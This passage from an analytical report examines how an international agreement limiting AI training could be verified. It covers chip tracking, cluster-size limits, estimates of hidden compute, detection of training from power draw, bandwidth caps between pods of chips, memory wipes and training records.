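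The feasibility of the checks is also in dispute. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could do it. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that they put nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to requests for confirmation.

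The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* raises a different objection, that a mandatory location function gives attackers another way into the chip. A rival state would have more reason to worry about this than an American company, because the state would be running firmware that its adversary had specified. The bill also covers only exported American chips, so it would give China no information about chips in the United States, or the United States any about chips that Huawei makes.

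### The 16-chip rule

The draft treaty limits unmonitored clusters to 16 H100-equivalents. It counts chips as one cluster if they are in the same place, if their machines can exchange data at more than 25 gigabits per second, or if they work together on a task over a network. Three standard servers with eight H100s each, in one building, would exceed the limit. So would a single GB200 NVL72, a newer Nvidia system that fills one rack.

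A simple division gives the time that a prohibited training run would take on a set of any size:

time = total FLOP ÷ (number of chips × useful FLOP per second per chip)

If a training run achieves 40 per cent of an H100's maximum speed on 16-bit numbers, each chip does about 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second. Sixteen chips then need about five years to reach the treaty's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP, and a thousand need about a month. Scher and colleagues estimate two years for 16 chips because they assume 50 per cent efficiency and 8-bit numbers, which the H100 processes twice as fast. Both calculations assume that the chips run day and night and that adding more chips doesn't reduce efficiency. The table also shows how much electricity the chips alone would use if they were H100s, and how useful satellites would be for international verification, according to the draft.

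| H100-equivalents | Time to 10^24 FLOP (16-bit, 40%) | Time to 10^24 FLOP (8-bit, 50%) | Power | Usefulness of satellites | Target date for registration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 hours | 70 MW | High | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 1.2 days | 7 MW | High | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 12 days | 0.7 MW | Some | Day 10 |
| 100 | 10 months | 4 months | 70 kW | None | Day 100 |
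| 16 | 5 years | 2 years | 11 kW | None | Year 2 |

A hidden cluster of about 1,000 chips is a particular problem because it could exceed the ceiling within weeks, and Scher and colleagues are unsure whether a verifier could find it. For clusters this size or smaller, they rely mainly on mandatory declarations, sales records, inspections and surveillance of the black market. Governments could also buy chips from their owners, or offer cheap electricity to owners who move their chips to a monitored site.

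The dates in the last column come from a staged plan in the draft's appendix, which allows two years to find sets of 16 to 100 chips. But the treaty text requires a complete register after 120 days. Fifty chips hidden for the full two years would have time to perform 10^24 FLOP under either set of assumptions.

A lower limit would slow violations further, and the draft mentions eight H100-equivalents as a possibility. But it would cover more small owners, who would be the hardest for the authorities to find. The existing limit leaves a gap because an operator could spread a run over many sets of 16 or fewer H100-equivalents. The draft forbids this, but counting large clusters would not detect it.

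### How much compute could stay hidden?

The most detailed public estimate comes from *AI 2040: Plan A*, a July 2026 scenario from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In it, the United States and China agree to move their AI chips to data centres that both can audit. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a contributor to the scenario, says the two countries could find 98.5 per cent of existing chips. Most are in data centres too large to hide, and customer records from companies such as Nvidia and TSMC would lead to most of the rest.

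The figure of 98.5 per cent is close to the pessimistic end of a range. Readers discussing *Additional research for Plan A* quote the underlying estimate, which assumes that China makes a competent effort to divert chips, starting a year before the agreement, and that the United States takes competent countermeasures. With 80 per cent confidence, China would obtain between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. An 80 per cent interval normally leaves about a one-in-ten chance that the hidden share is above the upper figure. The median was about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, without allowing for the chance that they are found later.

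These numbers come from a model and the judgement of the team that built it. The team says its members had different intuitions about covert projects and remain substantially uncertain. Epoch AI's smuggling estimate offers a partial check. Its 660,000 H100-equivalents were about 3 per cent of the world's stock at the end of 2025, twice the share that Plan A estimates would be missed. But many smuggled chips are presumably in commercial data centres that China could declare without much loss, and the world's stock is growing. In Plan A's scenario, it reaches about 200 million H100-equivalents by the start of 2029, and 660,000 would be a third of one per cent of that.

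Whether a hidden share of 1.5 per cent is tolerable depends on the rule. It would be far too much for a strict ceiling of 10^24 FLOP. At 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second each, 1.5 million H100-equivalents working together would pass that ceiling in about half an hour, and even 1,500 of them would pass it in under three weeks. Plan A aims instead to keep any secret project far behind the monitored ones. It calculates that a project with the hidden chips would need more than a decade to gain a decisive strategic advantage.

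Hiding so many chips would also be difficult. If they were H100s, 1.5 million would draw about a gigawatt. Satellites can probably find a site with 10,000 chips, so a state would need to spread them across at least 150 smaller sites, each with staff and suppliers who might reveal it. With newer chips, the state would need fewer sites, because each chip does the work of several H100s.

Several things could make the estimate too low. A state might start diverting chips more than a year before an agreement, or the United States might carry out its part badly. China's own chip factories could supply a secret project if inspectors did not control their output from the start.

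A correct count could also become less reassuring over time. Astral Codex Ten warns that once a university-sized computer can train a dangerous AI, no agreement between distrustful states can work, because anyone could hide a few machines. Plan A tries to delay this by restricting improvements in algorithms more tightly than growth in computing power. It argues that a new algorithm can leak to a secret project, whereas chips in a monitored data centre cannot. Ageing chips would also weaken a secret project, because AI chips typically stay in service for only a few years, and if inspectors control new production, the project can't easily replace the ones that fail.

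## Can training be recognised from a data centre's power use?

Inspectors who have counted a site's chips still need to know what the chips are doing. The chips' power use is one clue, because training and inference draw power in different patterns. In laboratory tests in 2026, researchers recognised training on a single chip with high accuracy. Whole data centres have so far been tested only in simulations, where several harmless workloads looked like training.

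### Why training has a rhythm

Training repeats the same step, which ends by updating the model's parameters. Inference has no such update. The update mostly moves numbers in and out of memory and does little arithmetic, so the chip's power use dips briefly.

In a large training run, thousands of chips take each step together. They compute at full power, then pause to exchange results. *EasyRider* (Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a training job on 50,000 chips might draw 35 megawatts while computing and 7 megawatts while exchanging results. *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (Ko and Zhu, 2025) models this cycle as repeating about once a second, with computing taking up 55 to 80 per cent of each cycle.

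Inference usually doesn't produce this regular pattern in power use, because users' requests arrive at irregular times and the serving software keeps changing which ones it processes together.

The rhythm also appears in measurements of real equipment. When eight servers trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, their power dropped at regular intervals on all eight, as *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models* (2025) reports. On a larger scale, a year of grid records from Dominion, a utility in Virginia, showed demand rising and falling about 0.4 times a second. It first looked like a fault in the grid's stability, but the cause was a repeating computing workload, according to Cheerla and Yogarathnam (2026), in *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?*

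### Where a sensor can sit, and what it reveals

A verifier could measure power where the site connects to the grid, at a rack of servers, or on the cables that feed a single chip. One meter at the grid connection covers the whole site, but its reading combines the power used by every job and by the cooling. Cheerla and Yogarathnam warn that such a meter can't always show why demand changed, since a drop in workload and a switch to backup power can produce identical readings. A probe on one chip's cables measures only that chip and can take millions of readings a second, but a large site would need tens of thousands of probes.

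AI chips also have built-in counters for power, temperature and memory use. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) read these counters once a second on nine types of Nvidia chip and distinguished training from other work with 98.2 per cent accuracy. Reading the counters adds no overhead, but the readings pass through the operator's software, so the operator could falsify them. A sensor that the verifier owns and protects from tampering avoids this problem. Baker and colleagues propose using such sensors to check whether a chip's power pattern contradicts the operator's declaration.

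Although none of these sensors reads data, code or weights, power use can still leak secrets because it depends on the calculations a chip performs. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) lists earlier attacks that used side channels to recover the architecture and weights of models, and even users' text. A fast probe on every chip could therefore be used for spying. A probe that samples less often might leak less and work almost as well. When Gargiulo and Kulp cut their sampling rate by a factor of 256, accuracy fell only from 97 to 95 per cent.

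A slow meter on the site's supply would reveal much less, but it could still show when a large run starts and stops and how long each training step takes. Step time depends partly on the model's size and the hardware.

### Three tests of outside sensors

In 2024, Scher and Thiergart described the differences between training and inference in power measurements as speculative. Three studies from autumn 2026 tested them. Gargiulo and Kulp taught software to recognise training from labelled examples. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, searched a site's total power for the rhythm of a large training run. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded only permitted work and looked for departures from it.

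| | Gargiulo and Kulp (September) | Kimpson and colleagues (October) | Kimpson (November) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sensor** | Current probe on one chip's power cables | Simulated meter on a site's supply | Current probe on one chip's power cables |
| **Readings per second** | About 10 million | 20 | About 200,000 |
| **Data** | 930 five-second recordings of an Nvidia H200 | Simulated five-minute records | 23.4 hours of recordings of an Nvidia H200 |
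| **AI models run** | 17, with 4 to 21 billion parameters | None | One, with 168 million parameters |
| **What the software learns from** | Examples of training, inference and non-AI work | Simulated sites without a large training run | Permitted work only |
| **What an alarm means** | The pattern resembles training | The site has a training-like rhythm | The chip is doing something undeclared |

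### Results on a single chip

Gargiulo and Kulp's software first classifies a recording as AI work or other activity, then classifies AI work as training or inference. It uses the shape of the signal, not the overall amount of current. The researchers tested it only on models absent from the examples it learned from, and it classified 97 per cent of recordings correctly. Always answering "training" would have been correct for 55 per cent.

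They also disguised training as inference in four ways, which slowed training by 28 to 69 per cent. Without examples of the disguise being tested, the software caught at least 99 per cent of the recordings for three of the disguises, but only 48 to 88 per cent for the fourth. Adding a rule that detects the dip in power during an update raised this to at least 98 per cent. Unfamiliar models caused less trouble than unfamiliar disguises. When the software had examples of the hardest disguise but none of the model being tested, it caught 86 to 100 per cent without the extra rule.

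One weakness of this test is that its inference recordings only capture models reading prompts, not generating replies. Generating replies is a large part of what a commercial service does, and it loads the chip differently.

Kimpson's method needs no examples of training. The verifier records the chip when it is idle, when it is reading prompts and when it is generating text, and software learns what these recordings have in common. The software then scores each later five-second window by how unusual it looks. In the test, it flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the windows that contained forbidden training, including training disguised in five ways.

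Kimpson also ran the monitoring software continuously for a day, set to raise an alarm whenever three of five successive windows looked unusual. The test included 188 episodes of training hidden within permitted inference, each lasting between five seconds and four minutes. The software detected all of them, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds for those that set off a new alarm.

There was one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work, and it came while the chip was idle. The chip was busy for only about 28 minutes of that time. There were no false alarms during inference, but 28 minutes is too short to rule out a true rate of about six an hour on a busy chip.

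The scores for permitted and forbidden work also overlapped. On the software's scale, permitted windows scored from 0.39 to 0.68 and forbidden ones from 0.66 to 0.71. Signals change from day to day. When Kimpson built a small reference from four minutes of text generation, the software flagged 29 per cent of the same kind of work on other days. A verifier would therefore need to record permitted work over several days.

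### When the reference recording is wrong

Kimpson's method depends on two sets of recordings of permitted work. The software learns from one set what permitted work looks like. The other set determines how unusual a window must be before the software flags it.

If both sets lack some kind of permitted work, the mistake is obvious. When idle time was missing from both, the monitor signalled an alarm for 99.97 per cent of the time the chip was idle.

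If idle time is missing only from the learning set, the software treats it as unusual. But idle time is still in the set used to choose the alarm threshold, so the threshold rises until idle time passes. With the threshold that high, the monitor in Kimpson's test missed all 188 episodes of hidden training. It also raised no alarm on permitted work, so the verifier would have had no sign that anything was wrong. An operator can cause the same kind of failure on purpose by training a model while the verifier is recording.

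A verifier can test the monitor by running known training and checking that the monitor raises an alarm. This test exposed the monitor with the missing idle time, which flagged only 0.17 per cent of ordinary training. The test doesn't expose every corrupted reference, because with some of them the monitor still flags ordinary training but misses better-hidden runs. The verifier therefore has to control the chip's work during the reference recording. Kimpson compares this to inspecting nuclear warheads against a template, where the hard part is proving that the template is genuine.

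### Results for a simulated site

Kimpson and colleagues had no power records from a real training site, so they generated artificial ones with Ko and Zhu's model of training and their own model of inference. Their detector looks for the once-a-second cycle. The cycle is hard to follow because its speed drifts, for example when chips overheat or network links become congested. The software therefore cuts five minutes of readings into overlapping 16-second frames, measures how strongly the power oscillates at each frequency, and finds the path through the frames with the highest score:

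V = (1/N) × [ΣL − Σ|Δk|]

N is the number of frames. L is the logarithm of the oscillation's strength at the chosen frequency relative to the typical strength in that frame. Δk is how far the path moves between frames, in steps of one-sixteenth of a cycle per second. A strong oscillation that drifts slowly scores highly. Irregular inference does not score highly because its strongest frequency jumps between frames, and each jump lowers the score.

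The software detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised large training runs when its threshold was set to give false alarms on 1 per cent of records without such a run. A simpler test that looks for a fixed frequency detected 98 per cent when the rhythm of the power use was steady, but only 23 per cent when it drifted moderately. The meter needs to take only two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. At one reading a second, detection fell to 33 per cent.

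A 1 per cent false-alarm rate would still mean about three false alarms a day, since a day contains 288 five-minute records. Combining the evidence from a whole day reduced this to three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days. Under this whole-day test, the best disguise the researchers found escaped detection for a day in 13 per cent of runs. In a small experiment, training an equally good model with that disguise took 93 per cent more computation.

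The detector did much worse at separating training from other rhythmic work. The researchers simulated five loads that train nothing:

- a program that performs every training step but discards the result
- a program that works out adjustments to the parameters without applying them
- a repeating calculation unrelated to AI
- a power controller that switches up and down
- inference requests that arrive in regular bursts

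They scored these loads with three classifiers that use other features of the signal besides its rhythm. For every kind of load, each classifier labelled at least 97 per cent of the records as training.

These numbers don't show how often a real site would produce a false alarm. The researchers made the first three loads from their own model of training. In the simulation, the program that discards its results was identical to training, so no classifier could have told the two apart. But some real equipment produces similar rhythms. On an Nvidia A100 chip, the researchers measured a cycle caused by the chip's power management that repeated 0.31 to 0.45 times a second, which overlaps with the range their detector searches. Large batches of inference, such as those used to evaluate a model, may also run in regular steps.

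### Why the results differ

The low false-alarm rate in Kimpson's November study does not mean that its software is better than the October classifiers at telling training from similar work. The software was in alarm 99.8 per cent of the time when the chip ran undeclared work unrelated to AI, and it also flagged training whose results were discarded. Both counted as correct alarms because the operator had not declared the work. The October classifiers had to decide whether a load was training, so flagging the same kinds of work counted as an error.

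A declared baseline helps most when an agreement requires operators to declare everything they run, since any undeclared work is then a discrepancy, whether or not it is training. The baseline cannot help if a permitted workload draws power in the same way as training, because software trained to accept one will also accept the other.

Software that learns from labelled examples can mistake permitted work for training. Kimpson applied two versions of Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier to the November recordings. The version trained on examples of disguised training flagged every window of prompt reading as training. The version trained without them flagged only 2.4 per cent of those windows, but it missed one hidden training run completely. Differences in the recording equipment may explain part of this. Rahman and Tajdari had similar trouble when they tested software on a different type of chip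 from the one it had learned from. Accuracy stayed above 90 per cent between types of data-centre chip, but software trained on data from consumer chips often scored below 50 per cent on data-centre chips.

Good results on one chip are weak evidence about what a site meter could detect, because the sensors also pick up different signals. A probe on one chip can record the brief dip in power during the update, which a slow site meter would miss. A site meter relies on pauses shared by thousands of chips, which a chip working alone doesn't have. On a single busy A100, the training rhythm changed the power by only about 0.4 per cent.

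### What remains untested at scale

None of the three studies measured a real cluster from outside. The largest uncertainty is whether the rhythm would reach the meter, because operators have good reasons to remove it. Sudden swings in demand can damage generators and other equipment on the grid. Southern Company, an American utility, limits a site's power swings to 10 megawatts at frequencies between 0.1 and 5 cycles a second, so a site with the 28-megawatt swing that Jensen and colleagues describe would probably have to smooth its demand.

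Meta has already eliminated the pulses that training produces in power use at a 150-megawatt site with 83,000 Nvidia chips. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes the software, which gives the chips filler calculations during pauses in training and slows training by less than 3 per cent. Monitoring based on those pulses at the site's meter could therefore miss a large run, even if the operator was only trying to protect the grid.

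Moving the sensor closer to the chips would solve the problem in some designs. Jensen and colleagues smooth each rack's demand with a battery, and a sensor between the battery and the chips would still record the swings in power. Meta's filler calculations run on the chips themselves, so moving the sensor would not help if it stayed upstream of the chips. A fast probe on each chip might distinguish filler from real work, but none of the three studies tested this.

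Probes on every chip would also multiply false alarms. If each of Meta's 83,000 chips raised one every 8.8 hours, inspectors would receive about 9,400 an hour. They could choose to respond only when many chips raise alarms together, since a large training run uses thousands of chips, but that rule is untested too. A commercial site runs many models for many customers, and the verifier would need recordings of each kind of work.

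A reliable detector of training could support a ban on all training, but it would be less useful for enforcing a cap on FLOP per run. Small runs and fine-tuning are legal under such a cap and have their own patterns of power use, so detecting training would not show a breach. Measuring total electricity use would not establish whether a run had exceeded the cap either, because total power use limits the possible amount of computation only loosely, as Kimpson, Baker and Graham found in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026).

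## Can a data centre be left able to run models but unable to train them?

Power monitoring can at best reveal training that has already begun. An alternative is to change a data centre's network so that its chips can still run models but would take impractically long to train a large one. Chips could exchange data quickly within a small group, but only slowly with anything outside it. Small experiments support the basic idea, but the limits might not stop a determined state, because some training methods need far less communication than the usual ones.

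### Why training needs a faster network

When a developer trains a large model, many copies of it process different text at the same time and combine their adjustments to the model's parameters after each step. There is one adjustment per parameter, so every copy has to send and receive an update about as large as the model. Inference needs much less traffic, because copies that answer different users don't need to exchange anything and a token of text takes only about two bytes.

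Data centres often have separate networks for the two kinds of traffic. AMD's *AI Networking Built for Scale* (2026) distinguishes the front-end network, which brings data to the chips, from the networks that link chips within a rack and between racks. In a server design with Cisco networking, the adapters that connect chips directly are optional for pure inference, but training needs at least 200 gigabits per second per chip. A help page from the cloud company CoreWeave, *What are the bandwidth limits per instance or public IP*, directs customers who train on several servers to a dedicated network.

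These networks are very fast. According to Amodo Design's *Network Traffic Hashing*, links between racks in leading data centres run at 100 to 800 gigabits per second, with 1,600-gigabit links arriving in 2026. A 400-gigabit link carries about 50 gigabytes (GB) per second. The eight-chip Dell server in Signal65's *Dell AMD Instinct Series GPU Cluster with Dell Networking* (2025) has ten network cards of that speed, which together carry about 500 GB per second.

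Suppose that a model has a trillion parameters and that an update takes one byte per parameter. Ten such cards could send the update in two seconds. If the verifier limited a whole rack to 10 megabytes (MB) per second, sending it would take

10^12 bytes ÷ 10^7 bytes per second = 10^5 seconds ≈ 28 hours

A training run with 10,000 updates would then take about 32 years. The same limit would let through about five million tokens of text per second.

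### From fixed sets to bandwidth limits

In 2024 Kulp and colleagues proposed that manufacturers build AI chips in a "fixed set", a small group of chips that have fast links to each other but are hard to connect to more chips. Scher and Thiergart adapted the idea to chips already in use. Special network equipment would limit the traffic in and out of each group of chips, or "pod", and inspectors would use cameras and visits to check that nobody had bypassed the equipment.

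Their example is Llama 3.1, a model with 405 billion parameters that Meta trained mostly in pods of 128 H100s. An update at two bytes per parameter is about 810 GB, and each training step took about six seconds, so a pod would have to send about 131 GB per second and receive as much. A pod that only read prompts would need about 85 kilobytes (KB) per second, or 1.5 million times less.

Scher and Thiergart then allowed for better training methods by assuming that a cheat could make updates 100 times smaller and send them 100 times less often, which would reduce the bandwidth needed to about 13 MB per second. To slow even such training about a hundredfold, they suggested a limit of 125 KB per second. Loading Llama at that speed would take 75 days, so the equipment would need a switch that allows full speed occasionally, perhaps once every 48 hours. A concealed radio as fast as a 5G phone could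 defeat the limit, so they suggested enclosing each pod in a metal cage that blocks radio signals.

In *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026) tested the idea on real chips, supervised by a MIRI researcher. They linked two servers, each with two Nvidia A100s, and measured the traffic between them. Ordinary training of two language models averaged 2 to 3 GB per second. Answering text prompts averaged about 10 KB per second, and generating images peaked at about 700 KB per second. Short videos needed less bandwidth than images because they took longer to compute. Sarbakysh and Moskvin concluded that a hard limit of 1 MB per second would work for their equipment.

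The test used only four chips, far fewer than a data centre holds, and the largest model trained had only eight billion parameters. The monitoring software also ran on the operator's own machines, so the operator could falsify its readings. Sarbakysh and Moskvin report that Amodo, an engineering firm, has built a prototype that uses a data processing unit (a programmable network card with its own processor) to limit the traffic of a single tray of chips. They regard its success as further evidence that such limits are practical, but give no measurements from it. For both sides to trust a limiter, it would still have to come from a supply chain that neither could tamper with.

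### Training methods that communicate rarely

The 32-year estimate assumes that copies of the model exchange a full update after every step. DiLoCo ("distributed low-communication") instead trains each copy separately for perhaps 500 steps, then averages the copies' changes.

When Sarbakysh and Moskvin trained a model this way, traffic between the servers fell from over 10 terabytes (TB) to about 100 GB. Their monitor still detected the run, because the exchanges came in bursts of 150 to 200 MB per second. But the test had no cap, and a developer working under one would not send data in such bursts. A cap's effect depends on the total sent. At 1 MB per second, 100 GB takes about 28 hours, while the ordinary run moved its 10 TB in about an hour and a half. The cap would therefore have slowed even the DiLoCo run considerably.

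It is uncertain how well these methods work for large models. In the studies that Scher and Thiergart reviewed, a model with 150 million parameters did about as well with 500 steps between exchanges as with ordinary training. A model with 1.1 billion parameters did slightly worse with 125 steps and even worse with 500.

SparseLoCo, a later method, also compresses each update by leaving out most of the changes. Developers used it to train Covenant-72B, a 72-billion-parameter model, exchanging updates every 30 steps and compressing them 146-fold from four bytes per parameter. With the same ratios, an update for a trillion-parameter model would be about 27 GB and take 46 minutes to send at 10 MB per second. If each step takes ten seconds, the chips would compute for five minutes between exchanges, so training would be about ten times slower than normal, instead of thousands of times slower.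 This estimate is rough because Covenant-72B used about 20 copies of the model and a frontier data centre would need thousands.

Low-communication methods work best when a whole copy of the model fits in one pod. Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification*, a design brief from a company developing such a system, aims to prevent this for new frontier models by giving each pod only enough memory to run the largest permitted model. Training takes more memory than inference, so training one copy of a model ten times larger would require the memory of 36 to 71 pods. Those pods would have to exchange intermediate results constantly, not just once every few hundred steps. A router would also send each request to a random pod, making it hard for one pod to reach a specific other pod.

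The table compares the estimates of how much slower training would be, even with low-communication methods.

| Estimate | Chips per group | Limit per group | Model being trained | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and Thiergart | 128 H100s | 0.125 MB per second | 405 billion parameters | About 100 times |
| SparseLoCo example above | One rack | 10 MB per second | 1 trillion parameters | About 10 times |
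| Lucid Computing | 72 GB200s | 125 MB per second | 60 trillion parameters | At least 350 times |

Lucid's limit is a thousand times looser than Scher and Thiergart's, but its estimated slowdown is larger because the model doesn't fit in one pod. Lucid obtained its figures with an AI research tool and had not yet built the system. It calculates that the slowdown could fall to about 25 times if the operator chose which pods sat behind each router, so it wants auditors to assign the pods at random.

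None of these limits affects training inside a single pod. On Lucid's assumptions, a pod of 72 GB200s performs about 2.9 × 10^17 useful operations per second, so it could reach the draft treaty's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP in about 40 days without sending an update outside the pod. Bandwidth limits are therefore much better suited to stopping the next frontier model than to enforcing a low compute cap.

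### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a program scores the attempts, and training adjusts the parameters to make successful attempts more likely. Clymer points out in *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* that a large part of this work, generating and scoring the attempts, is inference. A state could in principle generate attempts on its monitored chips and adjust the model in a much smaller hidden data centre. Clymer thinks that if 5 per cent of the state's chips were hidden, reinforcement learning might continue at close to normal efficiency despite the bandwidth limits.

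This objection is more serious than the one based on DiLoCo, because it would hold even if every low-communication method failed. Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested neither reinforcement learning nor LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that changes few parameters and so produces small updates.

The scheme would still require new versions of the model to reach the monitored chips and the attempts to get out. Clymer proposes three thresholds, any one of which would probably make training impractical with current algorithms:

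- Inspectors can account for more than 95 per cent of the monitored chips' computation or memory. The unexplained remainder would then add little to the 5 per cent of chips assumed to be hidden.
- The operator wipes the chips' memory every few minutes. At 100 KB per second, uploading even a 3 GB model takes about eight hours, so each wipe would erase it long before it was complete.
- Less than 0.01 per cent of the output can be covert, meaning that it did not come from the declared model. Published experiments with reinforcement learning already lose performance when they keep only one attempt in 16, and this threshold would leave one in 10,000.

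Checking for covert output means recording traffic and repeating a sample of the declared work. Clymer estimates that current prototypes would miss covert data making up as much as 1 per cent of the output, a hundred times the threshold. When the essay first appeared, Clymer knew of no prototype that met any of the three. A note added later describes the measures as feasible at short notice, especially repeating outputs and accounting for memory.

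The 95 per cent figure depends on how many chips are hidden. Plan A's estimate of the hidden share was at most about 1.5 per cent. A share that small would leave less computing power for the hidden part of the work, but it would also require stricter accounting, because an unexplained 5 per cent of the monitored chips would be more than three times the number of hidden chips.

Clymer expects that, unless AI greatly accelerates the research, it would take at least a year to develop algorithms that get round these thresholds, if it is possible at all. Training currently needs more communication than inference, but Clymer sees no fundamental reason why it must.

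### Memory wipes

A wipe erases everything a group of chips has stored, including any partly trained model. The operator then reloads an approved model through a fast connection. The hard part is proving the wipe happened, because the verifier can't rely on the operator's machines to report their own contents.

Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes* describes a test that doesn't require this trust. The machine fills its memory with numbers that the verifier can calculate independently. The verifier then asks for the numbers at randomly chosen locations and sets a very short time limit. A machine that has kept much of its old data will be missing some of the numbers.

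The numbers must be slow to recalculate, or the machine could keep its old data and work out each answer when asked. Amodo therefore makes each number depend on earlier ones. In its tests, the machine had one millisecond to reply. The processor could do about 41,000 of the calculations in that time, and Amodo used only numbers that took at least 65,536 calculations. The machine must also fill all its memory and drives at the same time, since otherwise the operator could move data from one to another during the wipe.

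Amodo first tried wiping memory on a Raspberry Pi, a small hobby computer, and overwrote more than 1,900 of its 2,000 MB of working memory. Based on later tests on a server with H200 chips, it estimates that wiping the working memory of one newer GB200 tray, a server that slots into a rack, would take 43 minutes. Wiping drives takes much longer. A 1 TB drive advertised at 4,000 MB per second averaged only about 160 MB per second over a full write, so a GB200 system with 15 TB of storage could take more than 24 hours. Both GB200 times are extrapolations, and Amodo has not yet wiped a whole rack.

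Drives also have spare capacity that ordinary software can't reach. According to one outside reading of Amodo's figures, a 24-hour wipe would leave about 110 TB of a full rack unwiped, enough to hold a hundred copies of a trillion-parameter model at one byte per parameter. Clymer calculates that wipes must cover more than 99.99 per cent of memory, because a 1 GB model would fit in 0.005 per cent of the chip memory in a 100-chip rack.

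The most promising improvement is to keep the drives outside the racks, so that a wipe has to cover only working memory. Amodo plans to study data-centre designs that allow this. It also plans to study writing to several drives at once and wiping part of a system at a time. It expects a stripped-down operating system to leave less than about 1 GB unwiped. With the drives out of the racks, sending random data from outside might be quicker than generating it on the machine. A rack of 72 GB200s has about 30 TB of fast memory, which one 400-gigabit-per-second link could fill in about ten minutes.

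That would still be too slow for a wipe every few minutes, but less frequent wipes could be useful. A 43-minute wipe once a day would take up 3 per cent of the chips' time. With a limit of 10 MB per second, uploading a full one-terabyte update would take 28 hours, so nobody could finish before the next wipe. SparseLoCo's compressed updates would get through, but after each wipe the chips would need the sum of all earlier updates, which eventually becomes about as large as the model. Clymer wants more frequent wipes because a developer might divide a model into small, independent parts. A 3 GB part would take only five minutes to reload at 10 MB per second.

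### What users would lose and inspectors would learn

Ordinary text services would lose little. A prompt of a million tokens is only about 2 MB, which takes a fifth of a second to send at 10 MB per second, or 17 seconds at Scher and Thiergart's stricter limit. Long conversations are harder to handle because services store intermediate results, which are much larger than the text, to avoid reprocessing the whole conversation for each reply. Some services move these results between racks, but under a tight limit the results would have to stay in one rack. Lucid's random router would make them hard to reuse at all, because the next message would probably go to a different pod, which would have to process the conversation from the beginning.

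Images and video need more bandwidth than text. In Sarbakysh and Moskvin's test, one image request every two seconds came close to the limit of 1 MB per second. Lucid calculates that a busy pod reading many images could take in 30 to 60 MB per second, several times the 10 MB limit in the earlier example. Scher and Thiergart suggest limiting most pods to text and more closely supervising those that handle images or video. Some services might have to stop generating images or video.

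AI agents would also need some re-engineering. Lucid would allow a pod to receive requests and return answers but not to open its own internet connections, so web searches and code execution would have to run on other machines. The restrictions would be much more disruptive for researchers who debug models interactively or fine-tune them across several pods.

The operator has to reveal very little. A limiter only has to count bytes, so the operator can encrypt all the traffic, and the verifier needs no access to weights, code, training data or prompts, though the amount and timing of traffic might show how busy a service is. A memory wipe returns only numbers that the verifier already knows. Loading a model at full speed is the most sensitive step, because someone has to check that the file is an approved model. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest sending the file first to a server that the verifier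 trusts, but the developer would then have to trust that server with its weights.

The operator could also restore the full network by changing the equipment back. Scher and Thiergart count this as both a strength and a weakness, because a state may agree more readily to a limit it can remove, but it could return to large-scale training soon after leaving the agreement.

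## How can the size of a training run or a model be checked?

Many proposed rules allow training up to a ceiling, such as the 10^24 FLOP limit in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. Detecting or slowing training does not show whether a permitted run stayed below the ceiling. To check this, the verifier needs a reliable record of each declared run, from which it can calculate the run's FLOP, and evidence that the chips had no time left for an undeclared run. Researchers have made progress on training records since 2023, though only with fairly small models. Accounting for the rest of the chips' time is harder, and works much better for a high ceiling than for a low one.

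### Fingerprints from the chips

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, set out a scheme that much later work builds on. Chinchilla is a language model that took about 5.8 × 10^23 FLOP to train. The scheme has five steps:

1. Governments track chips from the factory, so that the verifier knows who owns each one.
2. At random moments, about once every ten days, each chip's firmware copies the model weights in its memory. The owner keeps the copy, and the chip stores a hash of it as a fingerprint. If the timing were predictable, the owner could swap in other weights beforehand.
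3. For every run, the developer keeps a training record. It contains the settings, the data in the order of use, and full copies of the weights (checkpoints) from different stages of training.
4. Inspectors choose chips at random, check their serial numbers, look for tampering and collect the fingerprints.
5. For each fingerprint, the developer supplies the matching training record. A computer that both sides trust repeats parts of the training to test whether the record is genuine.

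The verifier can then calculate the run's FLOP from the model size and amount of training data listed in the record. The fingerprint alone would not be enough, because a chip usually holds only a slice of a large model and the verifier can't tell how many other slices exist. Developers therefore have to keep records of small runs too.

Shavit assumes that the most dangerous models will continue to need large training runs on data-centre chips. The scheme requires these chips to accept only approved firmware and reveal any tampering, but many of those sold by 2023 lacked the necessary security features. It also needs a test of training records that a state cannot fool, which Shavit left as an open problem. AI chips also run climate models and other scientific software, which firmware can't easily distinguish from training, so some chips would have to be exempt and the scheme could rule out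 violations only on the others.

Much of this has not been built yet. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) says that analysing logs and training records from sampled chips needs research and development, as does a more ambitious design in which a tamper-proof enclosure holds a second processor that records what the chip does.

### How many chips must inspectors check?

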